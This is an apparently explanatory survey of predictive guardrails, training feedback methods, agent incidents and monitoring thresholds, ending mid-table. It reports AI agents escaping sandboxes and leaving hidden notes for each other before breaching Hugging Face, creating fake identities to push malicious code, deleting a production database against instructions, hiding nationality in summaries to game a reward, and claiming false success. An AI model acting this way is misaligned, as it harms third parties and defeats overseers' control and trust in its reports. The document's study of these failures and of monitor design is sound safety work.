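A guardrail checks an agent's actions and can block them. Most guardrails check whether an action looks harmful now, so they miss delayed harm. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that upgrades a computer's main Python installation to get a project running. The upgrade works, but it breaks system services that depended on the old version, and repairing them may mean reinstalling the operating system.

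SafePred gives an LLM the current screen, the proposed action, the task, the plan, recent steps and a list of safety policies. The LLM predicts the next screen and how the action will affect the rest of the task, for example whether it will create an obstacle that can't be undone. SafePred doesn't simulate the steps in between, because its designers consider long simulations unreliable. If the predicted consequences break a policy badly enough, the agent gets an explanation, revises its plan and proposes another action.

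The evidence on delayed harm is thin. The reported percentages imply that 44 of the 100 test tasks from the OS-Harm benchmark concerned long-term risks. The agent complied with the policies on 41 of these tasks without a guardrail and on all 44 with SafePred. The paper reports a success rate on them of 22.7% without a guardrail and 35% with SafePred, but 35% is also SafePred's success rate on all 100 tasks. Subtracting the successes on short-term tasks leaves 11 out of 44, only one more than without the guardrail. SafePred's results against immediate attacks are much stronger. On another benchmark, WASP, it raised compliance from 54.8% to 97.6%. It also wrongly flagged 4.5% of safe steps.

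*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the general approach on office workflows and simulated household tasks. An agent worked with no forecasts, with forecasts it could request, or with a guardrail that blocked actions it predicted to be risky. Each cell in the table gives the score out of 100 with no forecasts, then with the guardrail.

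| Agent | Office: safety | Office: task completion | Household: confirmed safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8, 85.1 | 83.6, 82.4 | 23.0, 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5, 72.2 | 88.1, 88.2 | 20.4, 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4, 74.5 | 85.7, 77.3 | 28.3, 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5, 78.3 | 89.8, 85.2 | 27.5, 26.0 |

Blocking improved safety for all four agents in the office tasks, though two of them completed noticeably less work. In the household tasks, it clearly helped only one agent. Blocking also used 6.3 times as many tokens in the office tasks and 3.2 times as many in the household tasks. No comparison gave the unguarded agent the same number of tokens to use in another way, such as checking its own work. Optional forecasts were even less useful, and they lowered safety in the office tasks for two of the four agents.

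Zhao and colleagues then altered the forecasts to test whether their content mattered. With Qwen3.5-27B, replacing the explanation with irrelevant text raised the safety score by a further 3.5 points but cut task completion by 10.5. The guardrail kept its original verdict on whether to block the action, so this result doesn't show that the forecasts were useless. It suggests that the verdict provided much of the protection, while the explanation helped the agent find another way to do the task. When the researchers also reversed the verdicts, safety rose to 90.1 and task completion fell to 13.7, probably because most actions are safe, so the reversed guardrail blocked nearly everything and left the agent few chances to break a rule.

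In another test, the researchers replaced the prediction with the real result of running the action in a separate copy of the environment. Safety was 84.7, about the same as with predictions, and violations still occurred later in the runs. Even the real result of one action can't show harm that depends on what the agent does afterwards.

Models found it harder to predict violations further ahead. The researchers asked them whether the current action, or one up to five actions later, would break a rule, and compared the answers with recorded runs. Several models missed many more violations in later actions than in the current one, even when their overall accuracy held up, because a model can be right most of the time by predicting that nothing will go wrong. Some of these misses are unavoidable, because a recorded run shows only one of the ways the agent might have continued.

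### Hindsight and foresight in training

Lookahead can also change the feedback used to train a model. Two methods from 2025 come with opposite recommendations on whether an evaluator should see an action's consequences before scoring it.

In Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), the evaluator sees simulated consequences before giving a rating. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants that knew the details of three products and advised a customer who didn't. In ordinary training from feedback, the customer rates the conversation as soon as it ends, which rewards an assistant for making a product sound better than it is. In RLHS, the customer first decides what to buy and learns whether the product met the requirement, then gives a rating. LLMs simulated the customers and the consequences during training.

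The researchers scored the real benefit to the customer as −1 for a product that failed the requirement, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on its price. With one model, training on immediate ratings produced an average satisfaction of 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, and an average benefit of −0.71. Training on hindsight ratings instead lowered satisfaction to 0.41 but raised the benefit to 0.18.

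A study with 200 people gave similar results. Those advised by an ordinary assistant and those advised by an RLHS assistant were about equally satisfied at first. After learning the outcome, 64% of those with the ordinary assistant regretted their decision, compared with 23% of those with the RLHS assistant. The average benefit was −0.16 with the ordinary assistant and 0.43 with the RLHS assistant.

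The simulator didn't have to be very good. When Liang and colleagues replaced it with the much smaller model they were training, the benefit fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. They argue that the simulator's errors do limited damage because they don't depend on what the assistant told the customer, so the assistant can't gain by encouraging them. Evaluators therefore need little foresight under RLHS, since they only have to judge a result. But the simulation has to run far enough to include the consequences that matter. A purchase has one main consequence, which the simulator can look up in a table of product features. The researchers acknowledge that longer processes with several stages will need more elaborate simulations.

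Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) keeps the consequences out of the feedback. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, are concerned with agents that use an early action to set up a high but undeserved reward later. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the early action with that later reward. MONA trains each action only on

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate, made without seeing what follows, of how much the action improves future prospects. An agent then has no incentive to prepare a trick that pays off later unless the overseer already approves of the preparation.

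In one experiment, an agent wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, and its later reward depended on passing its own tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests and then poor code that passed them. With MONA, it earned less reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. In another experiment, an agent summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decided on them from the summaries alone. In the data, nationality perfectly predicted the rewarded decision. The agent learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone with ordinary training, but not with MONA. For example, it described the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

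MONA requires the early judgement that evaluators find difficult, but that judgement need not be perfect. When researchers added random noise to the overseer's estimates in a small grid world, the agent could still do the task without cheating. With more noise, it needed to learn from rewards several steps ahead, and it cheated again if it looked too far ahead. Random noise is also easier to tolerate than a consistent error, such as always approving confident plans. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) replaced the overseer with a learned model in the same grid world, and the agent learned the task less well. Training was shorter than in the original study, so it is unclear whether longer training would improve performance or bring back the cheating.

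An agent trained with MONA also misses good strategies that the overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder. They don't recommend the method for current systems, and it doesn't prevent cheating within a single step.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested using lookahead to supply the approval. In the loan task, they had a fixed copy of the model make the decision from the agent's summary, then used the resulting reward to score the summary. The agent again learned to convey nationality, because this raised the fixed model's reward. They conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on its actual results.

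The two sets of results are compatible because different parts of the feedback were unreliable in each task. In the shopping task, the first impression was misleading, but the outcome was a fair measure. In the loan task, the outcome rewarded the wrong behaviour, so showing more of it made the results worse. The migration resembles the loan task. Looking ahead to the tests at step 95 would favour the live copy, because the tests don't check the backup. An overseer who knows the risk of copying live files could reject the live copy at step 4 without any simulation.

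*From Control to Foresight* (2026) proposes showing simulated futures to the people who supervise agents, so that they can compare paths before approving an action. It illustrates the idea with scenarios but doesn't test whether the simulations improve people's decisions.

### Costs, missing conditions and rare harms

Looking ahead at every step takes a lot of computation. With three candidate actions, four futures for each and ten steps per future, a 100-step run needs 12,000 simulated steps. Looking ahead only at five set-up actions would need 600. Choosing where to look ahead can therefore reduce computation more than making each simulation more efficient. *Branch-and-Commit* cut its extra simulator steps from 980 to about 470 per game by branching only where the possible results varied widely. It also notes that results vary most at the very start, when the whole game is still to be played.

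Many environments can't be reset. A web agent can't take back an order or unsend a message, so Gu and colleagues could run tree search only on their own copies of websites. Even where a copy is possible, it may leave out the condition that makes an action dangerous. Suppose engineers test the live file copy in a sandbox made from a snapshot of the company's server. No customers place orders in the sandbox, so the files don't change during copying, the backup restores perfectly, and the engineers approve an action that fails on the real server.

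A world model can make the same mistakes as the agent, especially if both are the same LLM. An LLM that wrongly treats copying live database files as a safe way to back them up will choose that method and then predict that the backup works. Running ten simulations won't help, because all ten will contain the same error. Using another model as the predictor might help. In the one available comparison, Zhao and colleagues found that blocking raised Qwen3.5-27B's office safety score by 8.3 points when the agent's own model made the predictions, but by only 2.7 and 3.7 points when two other models did. Those models may have been worse predictors for these tasks, so the comparison doesn't measure how much shared mistakes matter.

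Rare harms are easy to miss even with a perfect simulator. If an action causes a disaster 1% of the time, 16 simulated futures have a 15% chance of including one. Reaching a 95% chance takes 299 futures, or about 3,000 if the disaster happens once in 1,000 times. A simulator that always returns the most likely next state will never show such a rare disaster. SafePred avoids this problem by using an LLM to predict which policies an action might break, so a violation doesn't have to turn up in a sample. Its coverage therefore depends on the list of policies and the LLM's reasoning, which Chen and colleagues identify as the limits in the cases where SafePred failed.

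## Early actions and harm in deployed agents

Extra scrutiny of planning and set-up actions makes most sense if those actions introduce most of a run's risk. The incidents that developers and public institutes documented in 2025 and 2026 don't establish that they do. In the best-documented cases, a condition that existed before the agent's first step made the harm possible, and people had usually created that condition.

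### Causing harm and permitting it

Suppose the old tables in the migration turn out to hold data that the agent never copied. Deleting them at step 60 *causes* the loss, because nothing else has to happen for the data to be lost. The write credential at step 4 only *permits* it, since the agent could hold the credential for the rest of the run without deleting anything that matters. The live file copy also permits harm, because it leaves no good backup to restore.

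Other early actions look ominous only afterwards. The agent lists the tables and their sizes in every migration, including those that go well. If it did so at step 2 of this run, an investigator might later read that as preparation for the deletion.

We can tell whether an action contributes to a harm by comparing the chance of that harm with and without the action. If an agent can get write access to a database only through a credential, refusing the credential reduces the chance of a wrongful deletion to zero. Granting it might raise the chance to only 1%. Listing the tables doesn't change the chance. An early action can therefore be necessary for a harm and still be a poor predictor of it.

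### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Most of them were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. They worked in sandboxes, isolated computing environments that were supposed to keep them off the internet. The sandboxes could reach an internal server that supplied software packages, and the agents used this server to exchange messages and to get out of the sandboxes. The timeline comes from OpenAI's August technical report.

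| Dates in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–26 May | Left notes for each other on the package server, then reached the internet through a flaw in it | An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access around 26 May |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the server and scanned the internal network | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
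| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Staff found the compromise, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7–13 July | Built a new message board, escaped through a different flaw and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI had resumed its cyber tests on 7 July |
| 16–20 July | Attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure | Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its agents on 20 July |

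The first odd action came on 8 May, in an unrelated training run. An agent had to complete a spreadsheet from online files that it couldn't open, so it tried to reach the internet through the package server, but failed. Four days later, another agent needed a missing file and left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. OpenAI had given the agents a shared login to the server, so they could post notes without breaking in.

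By 6 July, OpenAI had blocked the routes that the agents had used until then, so these early actions didn't directly give them access to Hugging Face. But the model behind most of the intrusion had been trained while the first message board and the internet access existed. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for unintended methods of this kind. The events of May may therefore have contributed to the intrusion by shaping the agents that acted in July. More basically, the intrusion depended on a connection between the sandboxes and a server that could fetch material from outside, which people had set up before any of these agents acted.

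A reviewer on 8 May could have known that an agent was trying to get around a network restriction. By 27 June, two weeks before the first intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, responders knew that agents were using the server to exchange messages and move through the network, but they chose the wrong response. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. Responders didn't need to forecast the breach to act on those signals, because the agents were already breaking the rules.

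The July breach makes some of the May activity look more ominous than it was. On 13 May, an agent with permission to use the internet searched Hugging Face's website for a missing file. The search was allowed and sensible, even though it now looks like a first step towards the breach. The same agent then used another person's leaked login token, which would have been wrong even if the breach had never happened. On 26 May, other agents used leaked tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face, but OpenAI found no evidence connecting this to the breach.

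The case also makes it harder to say what counts as an early action, because the relevant history stretched over many runs. On 10 July, one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials and posted them on the message board. Agents in later runs could find the credentials there at step 1. An evaluator that reads each run separately has no record of how the credentials got there.

The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour independently. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents developed a general way to cheat on ExploitGym, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it. The cheating was visible early in the episode, but four hours of work by many agents provides much more evidence than the first few steps of one run.

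### Ten runs out of 122

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) is especially useful because it also counts the runs in which nothing went wrong. It covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted a cybersecurity challenge. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

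In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that the attempt caused harm.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It had accepted this risk with earlier models and, by its own account, didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge by the intended route. A reviewer could have known about the internet access before any run began, but the agents also had it in the 112 runs where AISI found no unsanctioned action. A reviewer who predicted an unsanctioned action in every run with internet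 access would have been right only 8% of the time.

The risk also depended on which model had the access. AISI's figures imply that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. The other five models took none in 44 runs. The runs weren't fully independent, because some agents reused accounts and files that an earlier agent had left. Even so, the gap suggests that a permission fairly safe with one model may not be safe with its successor.

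Looking up a project's maintainers is normal for anyone who wants to contribute code, so that step looked suspicious only after the agent's later actions. But a live monitor could have recognised that creating fake identities was unacceptable before the agent used them to pressure anyone.

The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, but AISI noticed them only on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI thinks monitoring designed for the test could have caught the behaviour sooner. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI has since added real-time monitoring and tightened internet access, so these changes cover both the starting conditions and the agent's later actions.

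### A deleted database and a failed shutdown

The two security tests ran with safeguards reduced or switched off, so they may not represent ordinary work. PocketOS, a company that makes software for rental businesses, lost its live database during a routine coding task in April 2026. According to PointGuard AI's *AI Agent Deletes Production Database in Nine Seconds and Apologizes*, the agent ran into an obstacle in the company's test environment and decided to delete a storage volume. It deleted the volume, which also held the backups, using an access token created for the unrelated job of managing internet domains.

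The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Chandler's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (2026) reports that the agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless explicitly asked. Most of what is known about the incident comes from the company's founder.

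The agent was able to run the deletion command that caused the loss because its token permitted it. Before the task began, a reviewer could have checked what the token allowed and where the backups were. Someone who read only the agent's first actions might have found nothing wrong, because the agent hadn't yet tried to use the token. After the command started, nobody had time to intervene. The token needed narrower permissions even though the agent had been instructed not to run destructive commands. Fortune (2025) described a similar failure at the coding platform Replit, where an agent reportedly deleted a live company database during a freeze on changes.

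Even a careful plan may not reveal the danger. Before the deletion described in Alexey Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, the plan was to move the existing site first, then deploy the new version on a subdomain, and switch over only when everything worked. A reviewer could reasonably have approved that plan. The danger came from the shared configuration and the missing record of existing infrastructure.

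On 20 September 2026, OpenAI detected a problem with a training run but failed to stop the run promptly. A research model in a restricted training environment had found a gap in the network filtering and used it to contact an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. A more accurate evaluator would have made little difference, since the company already knew something was wrong.

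### Why incident reports can't locate most of the risk

People write incident reports after something goes wrong, and in a long run they can almost always find an earlier action that made it possible. They rarely count how often the same action came before a harmless result. If AISI had reported only its ten bad runs, open internet access would have looked like a much stronger warning sign.

OpenAI's shared login raises the same problem. Many of its research workloads used that login by design, so finding it in a compromised run's history does little to explain what made that run different. To measure the risk, researchers would need to know how often agents with the login misused the server, and how often otherwise similar agents without the login found another way to misuse it.

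Even with complete records, whether most of the risk comes at the start would depend on what "most of the risk" means. If the agents in AISI's tests could not have acted on the live internet without the access, refusing it would have prevented all ten cases, which puts all of the risk at the start. But granting the access would have raised the chance of an unsanctioned action only from zero to about 8%. In the runs where one happened, the agent's later choices account for the other 92 percentage points. The first calculation matters to a team deciding whether to grant access, while a monitor that has to identify the bad runs needs the information that arrives later.

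Neither calculation shows that the agent's own early actions are the most dangerous. Open access, the PocketOS token and the connection to OpenAI's package server were in place before the relevant runs began. An evaluator that scores only the agent's actions would not score them. The published cases support checking starting conditions, but they don't show that most risk lies in the first part of a run.

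A better test would take a random sample of all runs, including those that ended well. Researchers would record each permission, plan and set-up action, then compare runs that differed in one of these but used the same model on similar tasks. They would also need to look for harms that nobody noticed at the time. An early action with delayed effects may never appear in an incident report if the later damage seems unrelated, so incident reports could underestimate the risk of early actions as well as exaggerate it.

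### When people approve and interrupt

Usage data isn't limited to harmful runs, though it has its own gaps. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analyses millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026, some from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and others from customers who built their own agents on Anthropic's models.

By default, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it proceed without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with about ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

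That approach works well for mistakes that develop slowly. If an agent starts editing the wrong part of a program, a user can stop it and undo the changes. The approach works less well for a command that destroys a database in nine seconds, or for a credential with broad permissions that causes no visible problems until much later.

Users most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These figures are averages across whole sessions, so they don't show whether people correct the first few actions more often than later ones.

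The agent's own pauses are more closely connected to planning and set-up. When Claude Code stopped itself, it did so 35% of the time to offer a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a vague request and 12% to ask for missing credentials or access. People therefore get a say in many planning and set-up decisions. But a request for access can create a risk if the user responds with a credential that allows far more than the task needs.

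For agents that customers built themselves, Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Only 0.8% of calls appeared irreversible. If irreversible calls were spread evenly and independently, a 100-call run would have a 55% chance of including at least one. They probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so the real share of 100-call runs that include one is likely lower.

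The 0.8% figure also can't measure the risk from set-up actions, because Anthropic used Claude to classify each of these calls in isolation and couldn't reconstruct the sequences they came from. Using a write credential to make a backup would probably count as reversible, even if the same credential allowed an irreversible deletion 56 steps later.

A person's approval doesn't show that the person examined the action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention after repeated requests. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports that people approve 93% of permission requests. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests may deserve approval. To detect fatigue, researchers would have to compare how often people reject harmful requests at different points in a session.

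### The state of monitoring

In December 2026, AISI published an introduction to *monitorability*, which it defines as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood. Some of the most useful ones could also get worse as AI develops.

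Measurements published the same day suggest that this has begun. During AISI's tests of new models before release, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked properties that make monitoring possible. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, they report that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which one advanced AI agent monitors another by reading its actions and the reasoning it writes while planning them.

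An agent's written reasoning could matter most for judging its early actions, when the consequences aren't yet visible. On 12 May, an agent left the first note on OpenAI's package server, a small file uploaded with a valid login. A monitor that checked only logins and network traffic might have had no reason to flag it, but the agent's reasoning showed that it had realised it could use the server to contact agents in other environments.

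## Reviewing early actions when forecasts are weak

Even an inaccurate forecast can help someone decide when to interrupt an agent. A rough estimate of the risk is enough if a mistake would do serious damage and a pause would cause little delay. For some early actions, it also makes sense to wait for better evidence before deciding.

### When a pause is worth its cost

Let $p$ be the chance that an action leads to harm if nobody intervenes, $L$ the size of the loss, $e$ the share of that loss a review would prevent, and $c$ the cost of the pause. Pausing pays off on average when

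$$p\,e\,L > c.$$

*Alarm-Based Prescriptive Process Monitoring* (2018) sets out a similar cost model for business processes. It calls $e$ the *mitigation effectiveness* and notes that it often falls over time. The version in *Fire Now, Fire Later* (2019) also includes compensation for needless interventions.

At step 60 of the migration, the agent deletes the old tables. If a pause costs $50 in staff time and delay, losing the data would cost $100,000, and a review would prevent 80% of such losses, then pausing is worthwhile when the chance of a loss is above 1 in 1,600, or about 0.06%. An evaluator that put the chance at 0.5% when it was 2% would be wrong by a factor of four, but the company would pause either way because both figures are above the threshold.

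The live file copy at step 4 could contribute to the same loss, but the agent can replace the backup at any time before step 60. A test restore at step 59 therefore prevents as much harm as one at step 4. If 20% of runs stop before step 59, the later test also costs less, averaging 40 dollars per run instead of 50. After step 60, the same test prevents no harm because $e$ has fallen to zero.

Reviewers can wait for evidence before judging a reversible action, as long as they check it while it can still be undone. They need to review a permanent deletion before it happens, because the evidence that it was a mistake may appear only after the data are gone.

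Step 4 also includes the write credential, and waiting to review that is riskier. The company can revoke the credential at step 59, but it can't undo everything the agent might have done with it by then, so the credential needs a check before the agent receives it.

The formula assumes that a pause does no harm beyond its cost. An automatic intervention can also ruin a run that would have succeeded, as Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, show. They define the recovery rate $r$ as the share of failing runs that become successes with the intervention, and the disruption rate $d$ as the share of successful runs that become failures. If a share $f$ of runs fails without intervention, the success rate changes by

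$$f r - (1-f)\,d,$$

which is positive only if $f > d/(r+d)$.

In one study, researchers trained a critic to predict failure during a run. When the predicted chance of failure exceeded 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to the transcript. The critic had an AUROC of 0.94 on new tasks. Yet on HotpotQA questions, the interventions cut one agent's success rate from 64% to between 35% and 39%, and the other two agents gained nothing. Interventions helped only on ALFWorld, where the agents failed at least 84% of the time, and the largest gain in the full test was 2.8 points. The AUROC came from only 21 tasks, so it may mostly reflect differences in task difficulty.

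Vasudev and colleagues suggest estimating both rates in a pilot of 50 tasks before using a critic. In their ALFWorld pilot, $r$ was about 12% and the disruption rate $d$ was about 56%, so intervening should help if more than 82% of runs fail, and 89% did. These percentages are consistent with 150 runs, of which only 16 succeeded without intervention, so the disruption rate is based on nine of those 16 failing with it. Both rates also include outcomes that changed because of ordinary variation between attempts.

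A person who inspects an action and lets the agent continue unchanged should disrupt the run much less. The results are mainly a reason to avoid automatic corrections that tell the agent little about what went wrong.

### How false alarms add up

A check that seems accurate on one step can interrupt most good runs. If it wrongly flags 1% of steps and its errors are independent, the share of good 100-step runs with at least one false alarm is

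$$1 - 0.99^{100} = 0.63.$$

To keep the share of good runs with a wrong flag at 10%, the check could wrongly flag only about one step in 950. In practice, wrong flags tend to cluster in certain runs, which usually lowers the share. Depending on how they are distributed, a 1% rate per step could affect anywhere from 1% to 100% of good runs.

How often an alarm is right depends on the share of runs that are bad, as well as on the false-alarm rate for whole runs. In tests by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, AgentForesight located the decisive error in 59.5% of failed runs and falsely flagged 2.4% of successful ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro located the error in 54.0% of failed runs and falsely flagged 43.2% of successful ones. If 100 of a company's 10,000 runs were bad, these rates would give about 60 correct alarms and 238 false ones with AgentForesight, and 54 correct alarms and 4,277 false ones with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

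| Share of runs that are bad | Correct alarms at AgentForesight's rates | Correct alarms at DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.4% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 20% | 1.2% |
| 1 in 5 | 86% | 24% |

An alarm on a failed run counts as correct here only if it identifies the right step. AgentForesight raised an alarm at some step in about 77% of failed runs, and counting all of those alarms as correct would raise the 20% figure to 24%.

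Alarms that are right 20% of the time may be good enough. Reviewers would inspect five runs for each correct alarm, which costs 250 dollars at 50 dollars per review. At DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rates, they would inspect 80 runs per correct alarm. Choosing runs at random would take 100 inspections, so alarms at those rates would barely help.

### Thresholds for repeated checks

One remedy, a form of *conformal calibration*, is to set the alarm threshold using whole runs instead of single steps. For example, a reviewer can take 99 successful runs, record the highest risk score in each, and set the threshold at the 90th lowest of these scores. If a new successful run comes from the same source, its highest score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the ranking. The run therefore has at most a 10% chance of exceeding the threshold, however many steps it takes.

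PrefixGuard's alarms use it, and Huang, Hu and colleagues note that the limit holds only in expectation. A particular set of 99 runs could, by chance, produce a threshold that is too low. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, use a stricter rule that keeps the false-alarm rate below a limit $\alpha$ with confidence $1-\delta$. It requires at least

$$n = \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

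successful runs. For 95% confidence, that means 29 runs for a 10% limit and 299 for a 1% limit. With only this minimum, the threshold is the highest score in any of the calibration runs, so the monitor may miss many failures.

A single threshold works badly if scores drift during a run, as Yao and colleagues' rubric scores did. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own single-threshold monitor and propose a separate threshold for each step as future work (*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, 2026).

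The company can keep the overall limit by dividing it among the steps. Splitting 10% equally among 100 steps leaves 0.1% for each, and conformal calibration needs at least 999 successful runs to set a threshold that strict. If the company checked only five set-up actions and allowed 2% for each, it would need only 49 successful runs.

E-valuator combines calibration with a *sequential test*, which accumulates evidence during the run. After each step it estimates

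$$M_t = \frac{p_0(s_1,\dots,s_t)}{p_1(s_1,\dots,s_t)},$$

where $p_0$ is the probability density of the scores so far among failed runs, and $p_1$ is their density among successful runs. Suppose an evaluator gives a low score to 30% of steps in failed runs and 10% in successful ones, independently at each step. Each low score then multiplies $M_t$ by 3, and every other score multiplies it by 0.78. In successful runs, $M_t$ is a martingale that starts at 1. Ville's inequality, a result from 1939, implies that it has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10, no matter how long the run is.

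In this example, the alarm can't go off before the third step, because a low score at step 1 raises $M_t$ only to 3 and a second raises it only to 9. The test keeps false alarms from accumulating, but it doesn't make early scores more informative.

Sequential tests can greatly reduce false alarms. *Who Drifted* (2026) studied a related problem, detecting changes in an AI system or in the model judging it. An ordinary statistical test, repeated without correction, raised false alarms on 75% and 67% of unchanged data streams from two sources, compared with 3% for a sequential test.

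The true densities are unknown, so Sadhuka and colleagues estimate the ratio from a few hundred labelled runs and then calibrate the threshold. Their guarantee relies on new successful runs resembling the calibration runs, so a new agent, evaluator or type of task can invalidate it.

On HotpotQA, with a false-alarm limit of 40%, E-valuator caught 78% of failed runs and wrongly flagged 31% of successful ones. Treating the evaluator's raw scores as probabilities caught 84% but wrongly flagged 60%. A calibrated threshold on the raw scores caught 36% and wrongly flagged 12%, so it wasn't compared with E-valuator at the same actual false-alarm rate. If 1 run in 100 were bad, only 2.5% of E-valuator's alarms would be correct at these rates. In a test on math problems, stopping the flagged runs used 16% fewer tokens but lowered accuracy from 57% to 49%.

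A single calibrated threshold may be enough. Schirmer and colleagues found that one was competitive with E-valuator on mathematical solutions and harmful conversations, and that it raised its alarms earlier. Sadhuka and colleagues, however, had found E-valuator faster than a calibrated threshold. Schirmer and colleagues measured delay only on the failures that each monitor caught, which makes a monitor look slower if it also catches difficult failures late. The two studies also used different evaluators.

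Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, tested a calibrated alarm on longer agent runs. Their agent attempted 361 tasks on a desktop computer and failed 71, and in 64 of the failures it claimed to have succeeded. CURA computes a risk score $S_t$ from signs such as long outputs, phrases like "not working" and unexpected screens, then keeps a running total:

$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + S_t - 0.5).$$

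Ordinary steps bring the total back towards zero, so the alarm usually goes off only after sustained trouble. With a false-alarm limit of 10%, CURA caught 42.3% of failures and wrongly flagged 6.6% of successful runs. The median alarm came 31 steps before the end of the run. An alarm that went off after a fixed number of steps caught 34% of failures.

The study also measured how well the available information predicted failure at each stage. The AUROC was 0.69 when the agent had only run some read-only checks, 0.74 once it had a plan, 0.81 by step 15, and 0.84 by the end. The early signal came mainly from how much the system had deliberated, and simple measures of the plan's wording were nearly useless. Because each task was run only once, this signal may again reflect hard tasks more than bad starts.

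When a stronger model wrote the plans, the false-alarm rate tripled at the same threshold. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) similarly criticizes a conformal method for stopping a model's reasoning, because the method's guarantee doesn't carry over when the length or the signal changes.

The response to an alarm matters as much as the threshold. In CURA's tests, stopping every flagged run at a 10% false-alarm rate lowered the success rate from 80.3% to 72.3%. Letting a stronger model correct flagged runs turned 23 failures into successes and eight successes into failures, which raised the success rate to 84.5%. In Vasudev and colleagues' terms, the recovery rate was about 32% and the disruption rate 3%. At those rates, correcting flagged runs would help whenever more than about 8% of runs fail. Kumar and colleagues didn't try the same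 corrections on randomly chosen runs, so it is unclear how much the alarm contributed.

### Checks that don't forecast the outcome

Some checks test whether an action or a plan breaks a rule, which doesn't require forecasting whether the run will succeed. These checks can start with the plan, before the agent does anything. *Building a Foundational Guardrail for General Agentic Systems via Synthetic Data* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes Safiron, a model trained to label a complete plan as harmless or risky, name the type of risk and explain it.

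Real examples of risky plans are scarce, so the researchers had an LLM write harmless plans and then insert risks. The LLM changed one action, replaced several in a row, made the plan abandon the task for a harmful ending, or added a harmful detour before the original last action. The researchers used eight models, including one that wrote the training data, to build a separate test set, Pre-Exec Bench. They kept a plan only if three human reviewers approved it. The set has 1,001 harmless plans and 671 risky ones. The last column of the table is calculated from the reported accuracies.

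| Model | Risky plans flagged | Harmless plans flagged |
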